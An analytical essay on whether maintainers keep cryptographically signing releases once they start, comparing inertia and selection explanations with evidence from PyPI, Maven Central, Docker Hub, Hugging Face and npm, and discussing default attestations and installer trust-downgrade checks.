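A signature is more likely after an earlier signature than it is on average whenever signing rates differ between packages, and they clearly do. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, examined 60 popular GitHub repositories. Developers had signed 28.35% of commits in security projects, 12.77% in web development, 5.95% in databases and 2.55% in machine learning. If the four fields had equal numbers of commits and everyone within a field signed at the same rate, 12% of all commits would be signed. After a signed commit, the chance that the next one from the same field was signed would be 20%, but only because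 a signed commit probably belongs to a security project.

Inertia alone could also produce these figures. Suppose all PyPI packages are identical and have 47 files each, the average in the study. Before a package's first signature, each file has about a 1 in 850 chance of being signed. After it, the chance rises to 42.6% and stays there. Overall, 1.25% of files would be signed, as would 42.6% of the files that come after a signed one, as in the table.

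Whether it would help for a registry to require a first signature depends on which of the two models is closer to the truth. If PyPI had made every package sign one file and then let maintainers decide, 42.6% of later files would be signed under pure inertia, compared with 1.25% under pure selection, the same as if PyPI had done nothing.

### Heterogeneity and state dependence

*Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) gives two possible reasons why women who have worked in the past are more likely to work in the future than women who haven't. Working may change a woman's skills, wage or preferences, so that she chooses differently from an otherwise identical woman who had not worked. Heckman calls this true state dependence. Or women may differ from the start in ways the data don't record, which is called heterogeneity, and past work only shows who was already inclined to work.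 For signing, state dependence corresponds to inertia and heterogeneity to selection.

Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. If the urns hold different mixtures that never change, people who drew red before are more likely to draw red again only because their urns hold more red balls. If everyone starts with the same mixture but each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, drawing red itself raises their chance of drawing red again.

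A variant of the model represents fixed set-up effort. It adds red balls only when a run of red draws begins and removes them when a black ball ends the run. This version would fit a maintainer who sets up a key on a laptop, signs until the laptop breaks, and then has to repeat the whole set-up.

In Heckman's last version, the mixture drifts at random, regardless of what the person draws. Past draws still help predict the next one, but less and less over time. A maintainer who joins a company that requires signing and leaves three years later would produce a long, unbroken run of signed releases that looks like a habit, even though no signature caused another.

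To separate the explanations, Heckman needs histories of the same individuals. Applied to signing, the simplest version of the method is the equation

*d*(*i*, *t*) = φ(*i*) + δ × (number of earlier releases that *i* signed) + *U*(*i*, *t*)

Here *d*(*i*, *t*) is 1 if maintainer *i* signs release *t* and 0 otherwise, φ(*i*) is that maintainer's own inclination to sign, *U*(*i*, *t*) is chance, and δ is inertia. Using one average inclination for everyone in place of φ(*i*) makes the estimate of δ too large, because maintainers with a high φ(*i*) have also signed more in the past. The persistence table pools all maintainers in this way, so it overstates inertia, though nobody knows by how much.

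Selection may not be the whole explanation, however. Heckman found that among women past their childbearing years, earlier employment had a real effect on later employment, even after thoroughly controlling for differences between women. Careless controls greatly exaggerated the effect, and it was weak for younger women. Kaiser and Kongsted (2004) also found real state dependence in their study of West German exporters, *True versus spurious state dependence in firm performance*, and permanent differences between firms mattered less than earlier work had suggested. These studies concern different decisions and different people, but they are a reason not to assume that signing has no inertia.

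### People who chose to start

Even if the persistence figures from PyPI, Docker Hub and Hugging Face showed strong inertia, they would show it only among people who had at some point chosen to sign, usually after some trouble. Under an opt-out rule, a publisher's first signature would happen by default.

A publisher that signs by default would have no past effort to justify, so commitment would do little to keep it signing. But the savings experiment in Afghanistan suggests that a default can still start a habit.

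Maven Central is the only registry in the study whose maintainers did not choose to start signing. They weren't free to stop either, so its 96% figure measures compliance with a standing rule and doesn't show whether they would keep signing if it were optional. Answering that would require data on what they do after the rule is lifted.

An opt-out default would also stay on after the first upload, whereas PyPI signers had to provide a signature for every release. A publisher can therefore keep signing without having formed a habit, just by leaving the setting alone. The registry figures contain little evidence about that kind of persistence, so 42.6% could be too low as a forecast for a hub even if it is too high as a measure of habit.

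### Commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the only model hub in the study, and its figure is the hardest to interpret. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted commits as versions there because publishers don't mark versions consistently. But a commit can be anything from new weights to a README correction, so a model with one release and four minor corrections would pass the five-version filter.

The study measured persistence within repositories, and each model normally has its own. When a laboratory releases its next model, it opens a new repository and the count starts again. The 15.10% therefore describes whether people who signed one change to a model also signed later changes to it. A hub considering opt-out signing would want to know whether a publisher who signed one model goes on to sign the next, and the table has no figure for that.

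Some of these commits could not have carried the publisher's signature. Hugging Face's signing method requires git and a secret key on the publisher's own computer, but many people upload by editing a file on the website or calling the hub's Python library. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a basic library upload as a login and a call to `upload_file`, with no signing step. In both cases the hub apparently creates the commit itself, and it cannot sign as the publisher without the secret key.

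Yet some of these commits have a "Verified" badge. For one model, Hugging Face's *Commit History* marks a tokenizer file uploaded with the library as verified, while the commit that uploaded the weights, the most important file, has no badge. The most likely explanation is that the hub signs such commits with its own key, as GitHub does for edits in the browser, though the signing instructions don't mention it. If so, the badge records only that someone was logged in.

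The hub evidently didn't always do this. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for another repository lists several README edits with no badge. The practice can hardly have been common during the study either, or far more than one commit in 1,400 would have been signed.

This makes the Hugging Face row a poor measure of willingness to sign in both columns. Publishers who only used the library had no way to sign, so their unsigned commits weren't refusals. A publisher who signed the weights through git and later fixed the README in a browser lowered the persistence figure without deciding anything about signing.

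A repeat of the study today could make the opposite error and count the hub's signatures as the publishers' own. On GitHub, that error can be large. Sharma and Kancherla found valid signatures on 90% of commits in the repository of Redis, a widely used database. After they excluded commits made by automated accounts or on GitHub's website, only one of the remaining 312 had a valid signature. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, found the same pattern in 5.87 billion commits from public projects, where 50.3% of authors had signatures only from a platform's key and 0.74% had used a personal key.

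### Where real inertia could come from

Some inertia is still plausible. To make a first key, maintainers have to choose an algorithm, a key length and an expiry date, in addition to the other set-up steps, and they don't need to repeat any of this for the second signature. If this initial effort deters people and later signatures take only a moment, then signing once itself makes them more likely to sign again, as in Heckman's fixed-cost urn. However, Sharma and Kancherla point out that the set-up is specific to one computer, and a developer who moves to a new one may forget to repeat it.

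An automated build script is probably a stronger reason maintainers keep signing. Once a maintainer adds signing to the script that publishes a package, each release is signed automatically until someone edits the script.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how the project behind uuid, a popular JavaScript package, repaired a security flaw in three older versions on the same day in April 2026. The project published two of the repairs through its automated service, with the usual evidence of where they came from, and the third by hand, without that evidence. The release route explains the difference, not selection, because the project's attitude to security can't have changed between uploads. Five days later the project published the third repair again through the automated service.

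Docker Hub and PyPI may differ for a similar reason. In the two-type model they have almost the same share of signers, 2.8% and 2.9%, but Docker Hub's signers sign twice as regularly. Signing is part of the `docker` command, while PyPI's maintainers had to produce a signature separately and upload it. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the gap could also be due to PyPI ending its support for signatures and to the weight of very busy publishers.

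For a hub planning to make signing the default, it matters whether maintainers keep signing because they have learned how or because a script does it for them. Publishers who start by default never set up a key and learn nothing that would make the next signature easier, so the effect of skill would not carry over to them. The effect of a script probably would, because a script and a default both keep running until someone intervenes.

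### Later records, from 2020 to 2026

Santos-Grueiro's main results are the closest to a follow-up study. They cover releases between April 2024 and September 2026 in five registries, including PyPI, npm and crates.io (the registry for Rust). Across three of the samples, 188 packages had published at least one stable release with provenance or another attestation, a signed record of the automated build that produced it. Of these, 19 (10.1%) later published a stable release without one. Given the sample size, the true share could be between about 7% and 15%.

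That looks much better than PyPI's 42.60%, but Santos-Grueiro counted packages that had ever lapsed, whereas Schorlemmer and colleagues counted artifacts. A package that adopted attestations in August 2026 had hardly any time to drop them, so the 10.1% would probably rise with a longer follow-up. The maintainers had also, again, mostly chosen to start signing. Still, the result suggests that lapses are uncommon, at least over a couple of years, when an automated service does the signing.

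Maintainers on crates.io almost always kept using trusted publishing once they had adopted it. Across 26 packages, they went back to a stored token for only 3 of 519 later releases. But maintainers of 18 of those packages had set the registry to refuse tokens, and would have had to change that setting before going back. Their record therefore reflects both habit and the setting.

Sharma and Kancherla followed the GitHub repositories in their sample from April 2020 to the end of 2024, excluding automated accounts and edits made on GitHub's website. The share of signed commits rose after GitHub introduced "Verified" badges in April 2021, then fell from early 2023 in machine learning, security and web development. The share of committers with at least 50 signed commits in a year followed much the same pattern, and Sharma and Kancherla could not explain the fall. The decline is some evidence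 against the idea that people keep signing once they start, but it doesn't refute it, because the regular signers may have left these projects rather than stopped signing.

None of these studies follows individuals from their first signature onwards. Mockus has released data that would make this possible, with a record for each signed commit and links from personal keys to the authors who used them. Mockus also describes signers as more security-conscious than developers in general, which would favour selection, but the evidence for this is indirect. On one slice of the data, 99.5% of signers were classed as ordinary developer identities, against 94.4% of all authors, and the rest were mostly bots, placeholder names and the like. This shows that signers tend to be real people with proper email addresses, but it is weak evidence of how much they care about security.

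### How to tell the two apart

Individual release histories can be used to check, without a regression, whether repeated signing reflects only fixed differences between maintainers. If each maintainer has a fixed probability of signing any given release, then among packages with four releases, exactly two of them signed, all six possible orders are equally likely. The signed releases are next to each other in three of those orders. If they were next to each other in 90% of such packages instead of half, fixed differences between maintainers could not be the whole explanation.

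The timing of the first signature could also help distinguish the two models. In the two-type model for PyPI, signers sign 42.6% of their files from the start, so their first signature should come, on average, at the second or third file. Under the pure inertia model, it could come almost anywhere among the 47 files. Schorlemmer and colleagues published their data as a database, so someone could run both checks now, preferably on whole releases and with the PyPI data cut off before May 2023.

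Neither check can rule out that a maintainer's inclination to sign changed for outside reasons. A maintainer who signs only while working for a strict employer may start late and sign several releases in a row, even if signing once had no effect on later signing. Better evidence would come from people who began signing for reasons unrelated to their own wishes, for instance because a new version of their build tool started signing for everyone. If they kept signing after moving to a tool that didn't do it for them, the most likely reason would be that they had already started. Random assignment, as in the savings experiment, would give clearer evidence still, but no registry appears to have tried it with signing.

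## What happened when registries changed the default or the rule

Since 2005, several registries have changed how they ask for signatures. Most of the changes have a date, so signing before and after can be compared.

| Registry | Date | Change | Signing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 2005 | Required a signature on every file | 97.1% of files in 2023 |
| PyPI | March 2018 | Removed the prompts for PGP signatures from its website | The share fell, to about 0.3% of uploads by 2023 |
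| Docker Hub | September 2019 | Showed more details about each image | The share rose from early 2020 to mid-2022, then dropped to 1.0% of tags in 2023 |
| PyPI | May 2023 | Stopped accepting PGP signatures | No new PGP signatures on the registry |
| PyPI | October 2024 | Made attestations the default for some uploads | 17% of uploads in 2025 |
| npm | July 2025 | Made attestations the default with trusted publishing | By September 2026, about half of popular packages and a quarter of others, among those that release regularly |

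### Maven Central's requirement

Maven Central requires signatures, and Schorlemmer and colleagues found that 97.1% of its new files in 2023 had one. At least some of the exceptions came from other Java registries, whose files Maven Central exempts from the rule. PyPI used the same kind of signature, PGP, but its rate that year was 0.2%, so the signing method can't explain the gap. The rule probably does, though the data start ten years after it took effect, and nobody knows how many Java maintainers signed before then.

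A comparison within Maven Central is more informative about whether signing persists. Maintainers there must sign with PGP and can add a second, keyless signature through Sigstore. Santos-Grueiro found PGP signatures in 99% of sampled packages and Sigstore signatures on 0.1% of releases. Two decades of compulsory signing have evidently not made Java maintainers keen to sign when they have a choice. The test isn't quite fair, though, because someone who already signs with PGP gains little from signing twice.

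The rule increased the number of signatures more than it improved their quality. Only 72.9% of the 2023 signatures passed verification, so about 71% of all files had a signature that a user could verify. Expired keys caused most of the failures, followed by missing keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues applied a strict test, failing a signature if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid on release day. But among files whose key had expired, 16.8% were signed after the expiry date, so those signatures were never valid.

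Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend that other registries adopt the same rule, and note that it hasn't visibly hurt Maven Central's popularity. But Maven Central is the main registry for Java. A model hub might lose popularity under such a rule, because publishers who dislike it can put the same weights on another hub.

### PyPI gives up on PGP

By contrast, on 22 March 2018 PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in the daily share of signed files between the months before the change and the months after.

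That result needs some caution because signing on PyPI was already in long-term decline, and a before-and-after test on a falling series will tend to show a drop whatever date is chosen. The same test also showed a significant change on Docker Hub, which PyPI's website should not have affected.

A participant in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* recalled that 4% of uploads had signatures in 2016, against 0.3% in 2023. This doesn't necessarily mean that most signers gave up. PyPI also grew enormously, and uploads from new publishers who didn't sign could lower the share even if earlier signers continued.

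The totals in Schorlemmer and colleagues' study imply about 115,000 signed files on PyPI from 2015 to 2022, or 40 a day. In 2023 there were about 5,500, presumably almost all of them before PyPI stopped accepting signatures in late May, which is also about 40 a day. The published share for 2023 is rounded, so that year's rate could be anywhere from 30 to 50. An eight-year average can hide a rise and a fall, but these figures are compatible with a small core of signers who continued regardless of what the website showed them, while newcomers never started. If so, removing the prompts had more effect on whether people started signing than on whether they continued.

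PyPI ended its support for PGP signatures on 23 May 2023. Two days earlier William Woodruff, a security engineer at Trail of Bits, had published an essay calling them "worse than useless". He had audited recent signatures and found that about a third came from keys missing from the public key servers. About half of the keys he could find were not valid at the time of the audit, so a user could verify roughly one signature in three. Schorlemmer and colleagues, using a different method, put the valid share for 2023 higher, at 48.4%. Both shares are low for a security measure, and hardly anyone was checking the signatures anyway. Warsaw (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, quotes the PyPI developer Donald Stufft as knowing of only one tool that did.

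Barker (2023) accepted that PGP support had major problems but wanted PyPI to keep it until a replacement based on Sigstore was ready. The replacement became the default 17 months later. I think both audits show that Woodruff was right about the quality of the signatures, but Barker's complaint was about what happens to people's routines when one system stops before the next begins.

As PyPI (2023) announced, it still accepted packages uploaded with a PGP signature but silently ignored the signature. A maintainer whose release script attached signatures could therefore have kept sending them for years without noticing. Nobody had a reason to keep sending them, so a count of the discarded signatures would have been a good measure of inertia, but PyPI doesn't seem to have published one.

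After PyPI stopped accepting GPG signatures, some maintainers kept signing in places that its data doesn't cover. In *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant said that the projects of OpenStack, a large cloud-computing effort, publish signatures from their own release automation, and others said that they sign their git tags.

### Docker Hub shows more about its images

On 5 September 2019, Docker Hub began to show more about each image, including its author, operating system and hash, and new summaries of security scans. Signing on Docker Hub increased noticeably from early 2020 until the middle of 2022. Schorlemmer and colleagues ran twelve before-and-after comparisons, and the one for this update showed the largest effect. Signing on PyPI and Maven Central did not change significantly at the same time.

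Maintainers may have signed more tags because the update let visitors see more information, but the evidence for this is thin. The increase began about four months after the update, which mostly concerned details other than signing. There were also so few signed tags that one or two large publishers could have caused the whole increase by turning on signing in their build scripts.

By 2023 the share of new tags with a signature had fallen to 1.0%, but the number of signed tags had risen. More than half of all the tags in the nine-year study date from 2023, so 1.0% of that year's tags is about 50,000, roughly twice the yearly average of signed tags for 2015 to 2022. As on PyPI, the share could have fallen because unsigned uploads multiplied, even if most signers kept signing. If a hub reported only its overall signing rate, readers couldn't tell whether a drop meant that publishers had stopped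 signing.

### Attacks and official advice

Schorlemmer and colleagues found no significant change in signing after any of six attacks, three US government actions or three industry standards. The attacks included SolarWinds in December 2020, in which intruders slipped malicious code into updates to widely used software. Even the theft of data from Docker Hub in April 2019, after which more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, had no clear effect on signing there.

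It is safer to conclude that any response to SolarWinds or Docker Hub's own breach was small than that there was none. The tests for Maven Central and Docker Hub after SolarWinds, and for Docker Hub after its own breach, each gave a p-value of 0.021, which missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01 but would have passed the more common one of 0.05. The effects were about as small as the one on Docker Hub after PyPI changed its website, which was almost certainly a coincidence. Any response also appears much smaller than the difference between a registry that requires signatures and one that doesn't.

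Projects that are attacked themselves may react more strongly. LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, adopted attestations after attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026. But Santos-Grueiro counted 56 legitimate LiteLLM releases within 90 days of the attack that had no attestation, all published after the project had begun using them. This can happen when a maintainer starts signing quickly but still has an older release process that doesn't sign.

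Santos-Grueiro found that axios, a popular JavaScript package attacked in the same month, had already published through a trusted publisher before the attack. But *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, from the package-scoring service Commit, says that axios adopted trusted publishing afterward. If Santos-Grueiro is right, the attack can't have caused the first use, though it may have led the project to use trusted publishing more consistently.

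Attacks have also affected signing indirectly, by changing what registries do. When npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025, its owner, GitHub, meant to let adoption grow by itself, according to *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). After a series of attacks, GitHub began urging projects to switch. It also made publishing with access tokens less convenient by revoking npm's older type of token in December 2025 and limiting new publishing tokens to 90 days.

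### Attestations by default on PyPI

PyPI's replacement for PGP is the nearest thing to opt-out signing on a large registry. According to PyPI, a Python package has received an attestation automatically since 29 October 2024 if its maintainer publishes from GitHub Actions (GitHub's automated build service), uses trusted publishing, and uploads with the official publishing action, a ready-made script. The script signs through Sigstore under the build service's identity, so the maintainer does nothing extra.

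Enabling attestations by default was a key design constraint, according to *Attestations* by Trail of Bits, the firm that did much of the development. In *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, woodruffw says the default was "silently flipped" a few weeks before the official launch, so many maintainers must have published their first attestation without knowing it.

PyPI also verifies each attestation on upload and rejects any that fail, which avoids Maven Central's problem of published signatures that can't be verified.

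At the launch, Sigstore credited the default with rapid adoption, citing 20,000 attestations and coverage of just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded packages. The default takes effect only when somebody uploads a release, and about two-thirds of those packages had not released anything since the switch. Among the 120 or so that had, about 15% had an attestation.

The figures for the first full year are more useful. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of uploads in the past year included an attestation and that more than 20% of file uploads came through trusted publishing. If the second figure was only just above 20%, then

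17% / 20% = 85%

of trusted-publishing uploads had an attestation. That is a ceiling. If trusted publishing accounted for 22% of uploads, the rate would be 77%, and any attestations that maintainers added by hand outside the default would lower it further.

The remaining 15% or more were not all refusals. The default didn't reach maintainers who use trusted publishing from GitLab or another service, upload with a different tool, or still run a version of the official action from before the change. Among the uploads it did reach, the share that kept attestations on may well have been above 85%, but PyPI has not published how many maintainers turned them off.

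The prerequisites explain why a default that most people keep still covers only a sixth of uploads. If *r* is the share of uploads that meet the conditions and *k* the share of those that keep the default, then

share of all uploads with an attestation = *r* × *k*

With *r* at 20%, the total could not exceed 20% even if nobody opted out. Persuading the last 15% to keep the default would add three percentage points, whereas doubling the use of trusted publishing would add 17. About 19,600 PyPI projects had registered a trusted publisher when the default began, and more than 50,000 were using one by the end of 2025. But maintainers created over 130,000 new projects in 2025, so even if all the additional projects using trusted publishing were new that year, most new projects started without it.

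The PyPI figures are encouraging but incomplete evidence that publishers keep signing once they start. They count uploads over a year and don't follow individual projects from one release to the next. No one has published the attestation rate for trusted-publishing users before the switch, when attestations were optional, so we can't tell how much of the 85% the default added.

### npm does the same

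npm had let maintainers add an attestation with the flag `--provenance` since 2023. In July 2025 it made this automatic for packages that use trusted publishing. GitHub describes a true opt-out: a maintainer can turn attestations off by setting `NPM_CONFIG_PROVENANCE=false`. The prerequisites resemble PyPI's. The package has to come from GitHub's or GitLab's own build machines, with a recent version of npm's software, and from a public source repository.

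Two small counts from 2026 differ widely. On 13 April, six of the 50 most-downloaded packages (12%) had an attestation on their latest version. Commit reported 13 of 27, or about half.

The counts differ mainly because they cover different packages. The first covers the top 50 by weekly downloads, which favours small utilities that other packages pull in automatically. One maintainer publishes 13 of those 50, none with an attestation. Commit's list includes well-known packages outside the top 50, such as React, Vite and webpack. The counts agree on ten of the eleven packages that appear in both lists. The exception is uuid, which had no attestation on 13 April but released a new version through a trusted publisher six days later.

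Commit's headline also doesn't match its own table, which lists 25 packages, nine with attestations. Even if the two packages missing from the table both had attestations, the total would be 11 of 27. Commit also treats every attestation as a sign of trusted publishing, although a maintainer can produce one with an ordinary token and the older flag.

Santos-Grueiro's samples are a better guide. Among npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of the randomly drawn ones had published with an attestation. Pooling the PyPI samples the same way gives about 48% and 26%. The two registries' rates are almost equal, though PyPI's default started nine months earlier.

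Across whole registries the figures are far lower. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest file of each package on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems and found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation or a comparable record. This is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's higher figure, which covers only packages that release often. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only about 14% of randomly drawn candidates had released often enough to qualify. If a quarter of those use attestations and the inactive packages have none, the overall share is about 3.5%. A hub that introduced default signing would likewise leave its existing models unsigned until their publishers uploaded something new.

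### Who ends up with attestations

Solarin and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that selection matters. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from their public source code and checked whether each result matched the published file. Packages with attestations matched much more often. An attestation records which version of the source to use, which could explain the difference, so the researchers repeated the test on the same packages while ignoring the attestations.

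Using attestations added only 3.6 percentage points to the share of packages that could be verified on PyPI, and 1.5 points on npm. Even when the attestations weren't used, that share was higher among packages that had them than among those that didn't, by 39.9 points on PyPI and 24.5 on npm. Projects with attestations evidently have more orderly release processes to begin with.

This limits what a hub can infer from PyPI's 85%. Maintainers received the default only if they had automated releases and set up trusted publishing, and people who do that are probably more willing than average to leave a security feature on. They also have less reason to turn signing off, because automated releases rarely go wrong in a way that would prompt it. A default for everyone would also reach maintainers who release by hand, in a hurry, from whatever computer is available.

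A package may lack an attestation because its maintainer made a careful decision about security. In late 2025, the OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing More Securely on npm* advised maintainers of critical JavaScript packages against using trusted publishing for the time being. The foundation, which supports many widely used projects, recommended that small, critical ones publish from a maintainer's own computer with a second login step. Anyone who followed this advice was not covered by npm's default attestation.

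Its main security objection was that npm couldn't yet guarantee a second login step for trusted publishing. An attacker who took over an account could also edit the protection or turn it off. Other complaints were practical. Maintainers had to set up each package separately, and some look after hundreds. A capital letter in the wrong place or a mismatched address could break the attestation without warning or make the release fail with a confusing error.

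npm has since dealt with part of this. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* recommends staged publishing, in which the build service uploads a version but a person has to approve it before anyone can install it. It also lets a package have several trusted-publishing configurations. Previously there could be only one, and maintainers with separate routes for stable and test versions sometimes kept a long-lived token for whatever the single configuration didn't cover. Each such token left open a way to publish without an attestation, so the change removes one cause of lapses that has nothing to do with a maintainer's willingness to sign. The announcement mentions no way to set up many packages at once, which for a maintainer with hundreds of them may be the larger obstacle.

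## How signing stops, and whether anyone notices

A publisher can stop signing without deciding to. Some causes affect a single release, and others affect every release until somebody repairs something.

| Cause | What happens | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate opt-out | The publisher turns signing off | Until the publisher turns it on again |
| Manual release | The publisher uploads from a laptop and bypasses the build service that signs | Often one release |
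| Backport (a repair to an older version) | The older version's release process doesn't sign | Every release of that older version |
| New build service | The project moves to a service where nobody has set up signing | Until someone sets it up |
| Expired or lost key | Signing fails, or produces signatures that users can't verify | Until the publisher renews or replaces the key |
| Withdrawn tool | The registry or toolmaker ends support | Until the publisher adopts a replacement |

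Only the first of these is a refusal to sign, but most of them look the same in a registry's data, as an unsigned release from a publisher who used to sign. An expired key is the exception, since it can leave a signature that fails the check.

If a hub signed every upload itself with short-lived keys, several of these causes would go away. Manual uploads would get signatures too, and publishers would have no keys to lose. They could still opt out, and the hub could still drop the tool.

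### Why practitioners change signing tools

Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2025). The most common difficulty was key management, which ten of them named. They had to protect the secret key and get the public key to users. One person at a telecommunications company said that many smaller teams had looked at what signing involves and decided they couldn't manage it.

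That remark is second-hand, and it is about as close as the study gets to an account from someone who gave up signing. All 18 people interviewed said their organisations signed their final products, so the interviews can help explain why signing is a burden, but not how often people stop because of it.

A second paper, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues' *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, is about the tools themselves. It draws on 17 of the first paper's 18 people, so where the two papers agree, the second adds little independent support. Thirteen of the 17 worked for organisations that used Sigstore. Six of those had used no signing tool before, three had switched from PGP, two from Notary (the system behind Docker's signatures) and two from in-house tools.

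People who had left PGP complained of key management, a steep learning curve and poor integration with newer software. Those who had left Notary mentioned compatibility problems, infrequent updates and what their customers wanted. None of them had stopped signing. Organisations mostly changed tools slowly, and some kept PGP running beside Sigstore during the move, which avoids a gap like the one PyPI left between its two systems. But a downloader who checks only for the old kind of signature will still see what looks like a lapse when the publisher drops the old tool.

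Sigstore gave people new reasons to hesitate to sign. Four participants had hit the public service's limit on how many signatures a user can make in a given time, and one said the service could not meet their company's needs. Six had trouble with the public log, either because it could expose private information or because they needed to check signatures on machines with no network connection. One had trouble connecting Sigstore to GitLab and Jenkins, two common build services, so a team that wants to sign might stop signing just because it moved its builds.

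A publisher who uploads a few public models a year would rarely run into these problems, but a hub that signed for everyone would hit the rate limit immediately unless it ran its own copy of the service or made an arrangement with Sigstore.

### Signatures that fail the check

Publishers can also keep signing while their signatures become useless. Schorlemmer and colleagues tested the signatures in the four registries they studied and recorded why some failed.

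| | PyPI | Maven Central | Docker Hub | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, 2015–2023 | 50.2% | 68.5% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Valid, 2023 only | 48.4% | 72.9% | 100% | 23.9% |
| Expired key, 2023 | 6.6% | 15.0% | – | Unknown |
| Missing public key, 2023 | 23.4% | 7.3% | – | Unknown |
| Revoked key, 2023 | 18.5% | 0.5% | – | Unknown |
| Other faults, 2023 | 3.1% | 4.4% | – | Unknown |

Docker Hub got a perfect score partly because its signing tool won't upload a bad signature and the study could record only whether a signature was present. Rejecting bad signatures is still an advantage over PGP, where a maintainer can publish faulty signatures for years without being told.

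On Hugging Face, 296 of about 1,240 signed commits in 2023 passed verification. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out why the rest failed, because Hugging Face declined to give them the public keys and they had to rely on the website's own badges. Some publishers may have signed correctly but never added the key to their account. Few people signed at all, and whatever the reason for the failures, about three-quarters of their signed commits gave visitors no assurance.

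Publishers don't seem to get better at signing with practice. The study found no change in signature validity over time within any registry, although the mix of faults on Maven Central changed, with fewer revoked keys and more missing ones.

When a key expires, a maintainer may keep signing without noticing a problem. Among PyPI signatures whose key eventually expired, 11.4% were dated after the expiry, compared with 16.8% on Maven Central. The dates come from the signer's own computer, so they don't prove when the file was signed. GPG, the usual program for PGP signatures, normally refuses to sign with an expired key, so many of these maintainers had probably extended the key on their own machine without sending the new date to the public key servers. They would have seen nothing wrong, but anyone who fetched the public key from a server would have seen an expired one.

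The other signatures in this group were valid when the maintainers made them, but the keys later expired. The typical key had 1.37 years left when its owner used it on Maven Central, and 1.93 years on PyPI. Users usually couldn't fix the problem by upgrading, because only 26.7% of the Maven cases and 8.0% of the PyPI cases had a newer version with an unexpired key. Some of these packages were probably abandoned.

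Keyless signing removes most of this trouble. A hub should still verify each signature at upload, as PyPI now does with attestations, to catch faulty signatures while the publisher is still working on the release.

### How long an unbroken run lasts

A persistence rate that sounds high can still produce frequent lapses. Suppose a publisher signs each release with probability *p*, and whether one release has a signature tells us nothing about the next. Then

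probability of *n* signed releases in a row = *p*ⁿ

Docker Hub's figure of 88.3% is the highest of any registry without a mandate, though it isn't strictly a rate per release. If it were, a publisher would have about a 29% chance (0.883¹⁰) of signing ten releases in a row, and the first lapse would come, on average, around the ninth release. At 99% per release, the chance would be about 90%, and the first lapse would come, on average, at the hundredth release.

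The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. A broken build script affects every release until someone fixes it, and some publishers are more careful than others. In an extreme case, 883 of every 1,000 publishers always sign and the other 117 never sign again. The rate per release is still 88.3%, but 88.3% of publishers also sign ten releases in a row. If each publisher has its own fixed rate, the true share with an unbroken run is between 29% and 88.3%.

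For a downloader, these runs determine what a missing signature is worth as a warning. If honest publishers omit a signature with probability 1 − *p*, and an attacker can never produce one, then

odds of an attack after seeing no signature = odds before × 1 / (1 − *p*)

Suppose one release in 100,000 comes from an attacker. At 88.3% persistence, a missing signature raises the chance to about 1 in 11,700. At 99% it raises it to about 1 in 1,000. The warning is nearly twelve times as informative in the second case, and 999 of every 1,000 alarms are still false. (Attackers do sometimes obtain valid attestations, which weakens the warning further.)

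### Refusing a release with weaker evidence

Some programs that install JavaScript packages already use a publisher's past record in this way. One is pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer. With its `trustPolicy` setting on `no-downgrade`, an option introduced in *pnpm 10.21* (Kochan), pnpm stops an installation if the chosen version has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. A release from a trusted publisher ranks highest, followed by one with only provenance (the attestation that records how a package was built), then one with neither. pnpm later tightened the top level to require provenance as well as a trusted publisher.

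Most people who check signatures need to know in advance which packages should have them. This rule determines that from each package's own history. A package that has never had an attestation installs as before, so users can turn the rule on even though most packages have none.

Ledger's *NPM package attestation verification* gives an example of a blocked installation. Ledger makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, and its instructions show what happened when a developer installed one of its packages, `@ledgerhq/context-module`:

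1. The package needs `ethers`, a library for the Ethereum blockchain.
2. `ethers` needs `@types/node`, a set of descriptions of the functions in Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser).
3. `@types/node` needs `undici-types`, a similar set for a networking library.
4. pnpm found that the chosen version of `undici-types` had weaker evidence than some version published before it.
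5. It stopped the whole installation and reported a "high-risk trust downgrade", with a possible takeover of the package.

The developer had not asked for `undici-types` and may never have heard of it. The package's record is mixed. npm's entry for version 7.21.0 includes provenance, but the blocked version had less evidence than an earlier one.

pnpm compares versions by publication date instead of version number, and it compares stable releases only with other stable releases. One well-documented stable release therefore sets the standard for all the stable releases that follow. A maintainer who tries attestations once and goes back to the old method will trigger the alarm each time, unless users make an exception. If downloaders of models adopted such a rule, opting out would cost a publisher much more after the first signed upload than before it. That would help to keep publishers signing,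 but it would also give a doubtful publisher a reason to opt out straight away.

aube, another JavaScript installer, has the same rule and documents what tends to set it off. According to aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, a maintainer may have published a release or backport by hand, or taken a shortcut that skipped the job that adds provenance. Two versions of a package under development side by side may have different release scripts. Or the package may be fine, and a mirror has dropped the evidence. aube treats the first three as faults in packaging even when nothing malicious has happened, on the view that a project with a trusted release route should use it every time.

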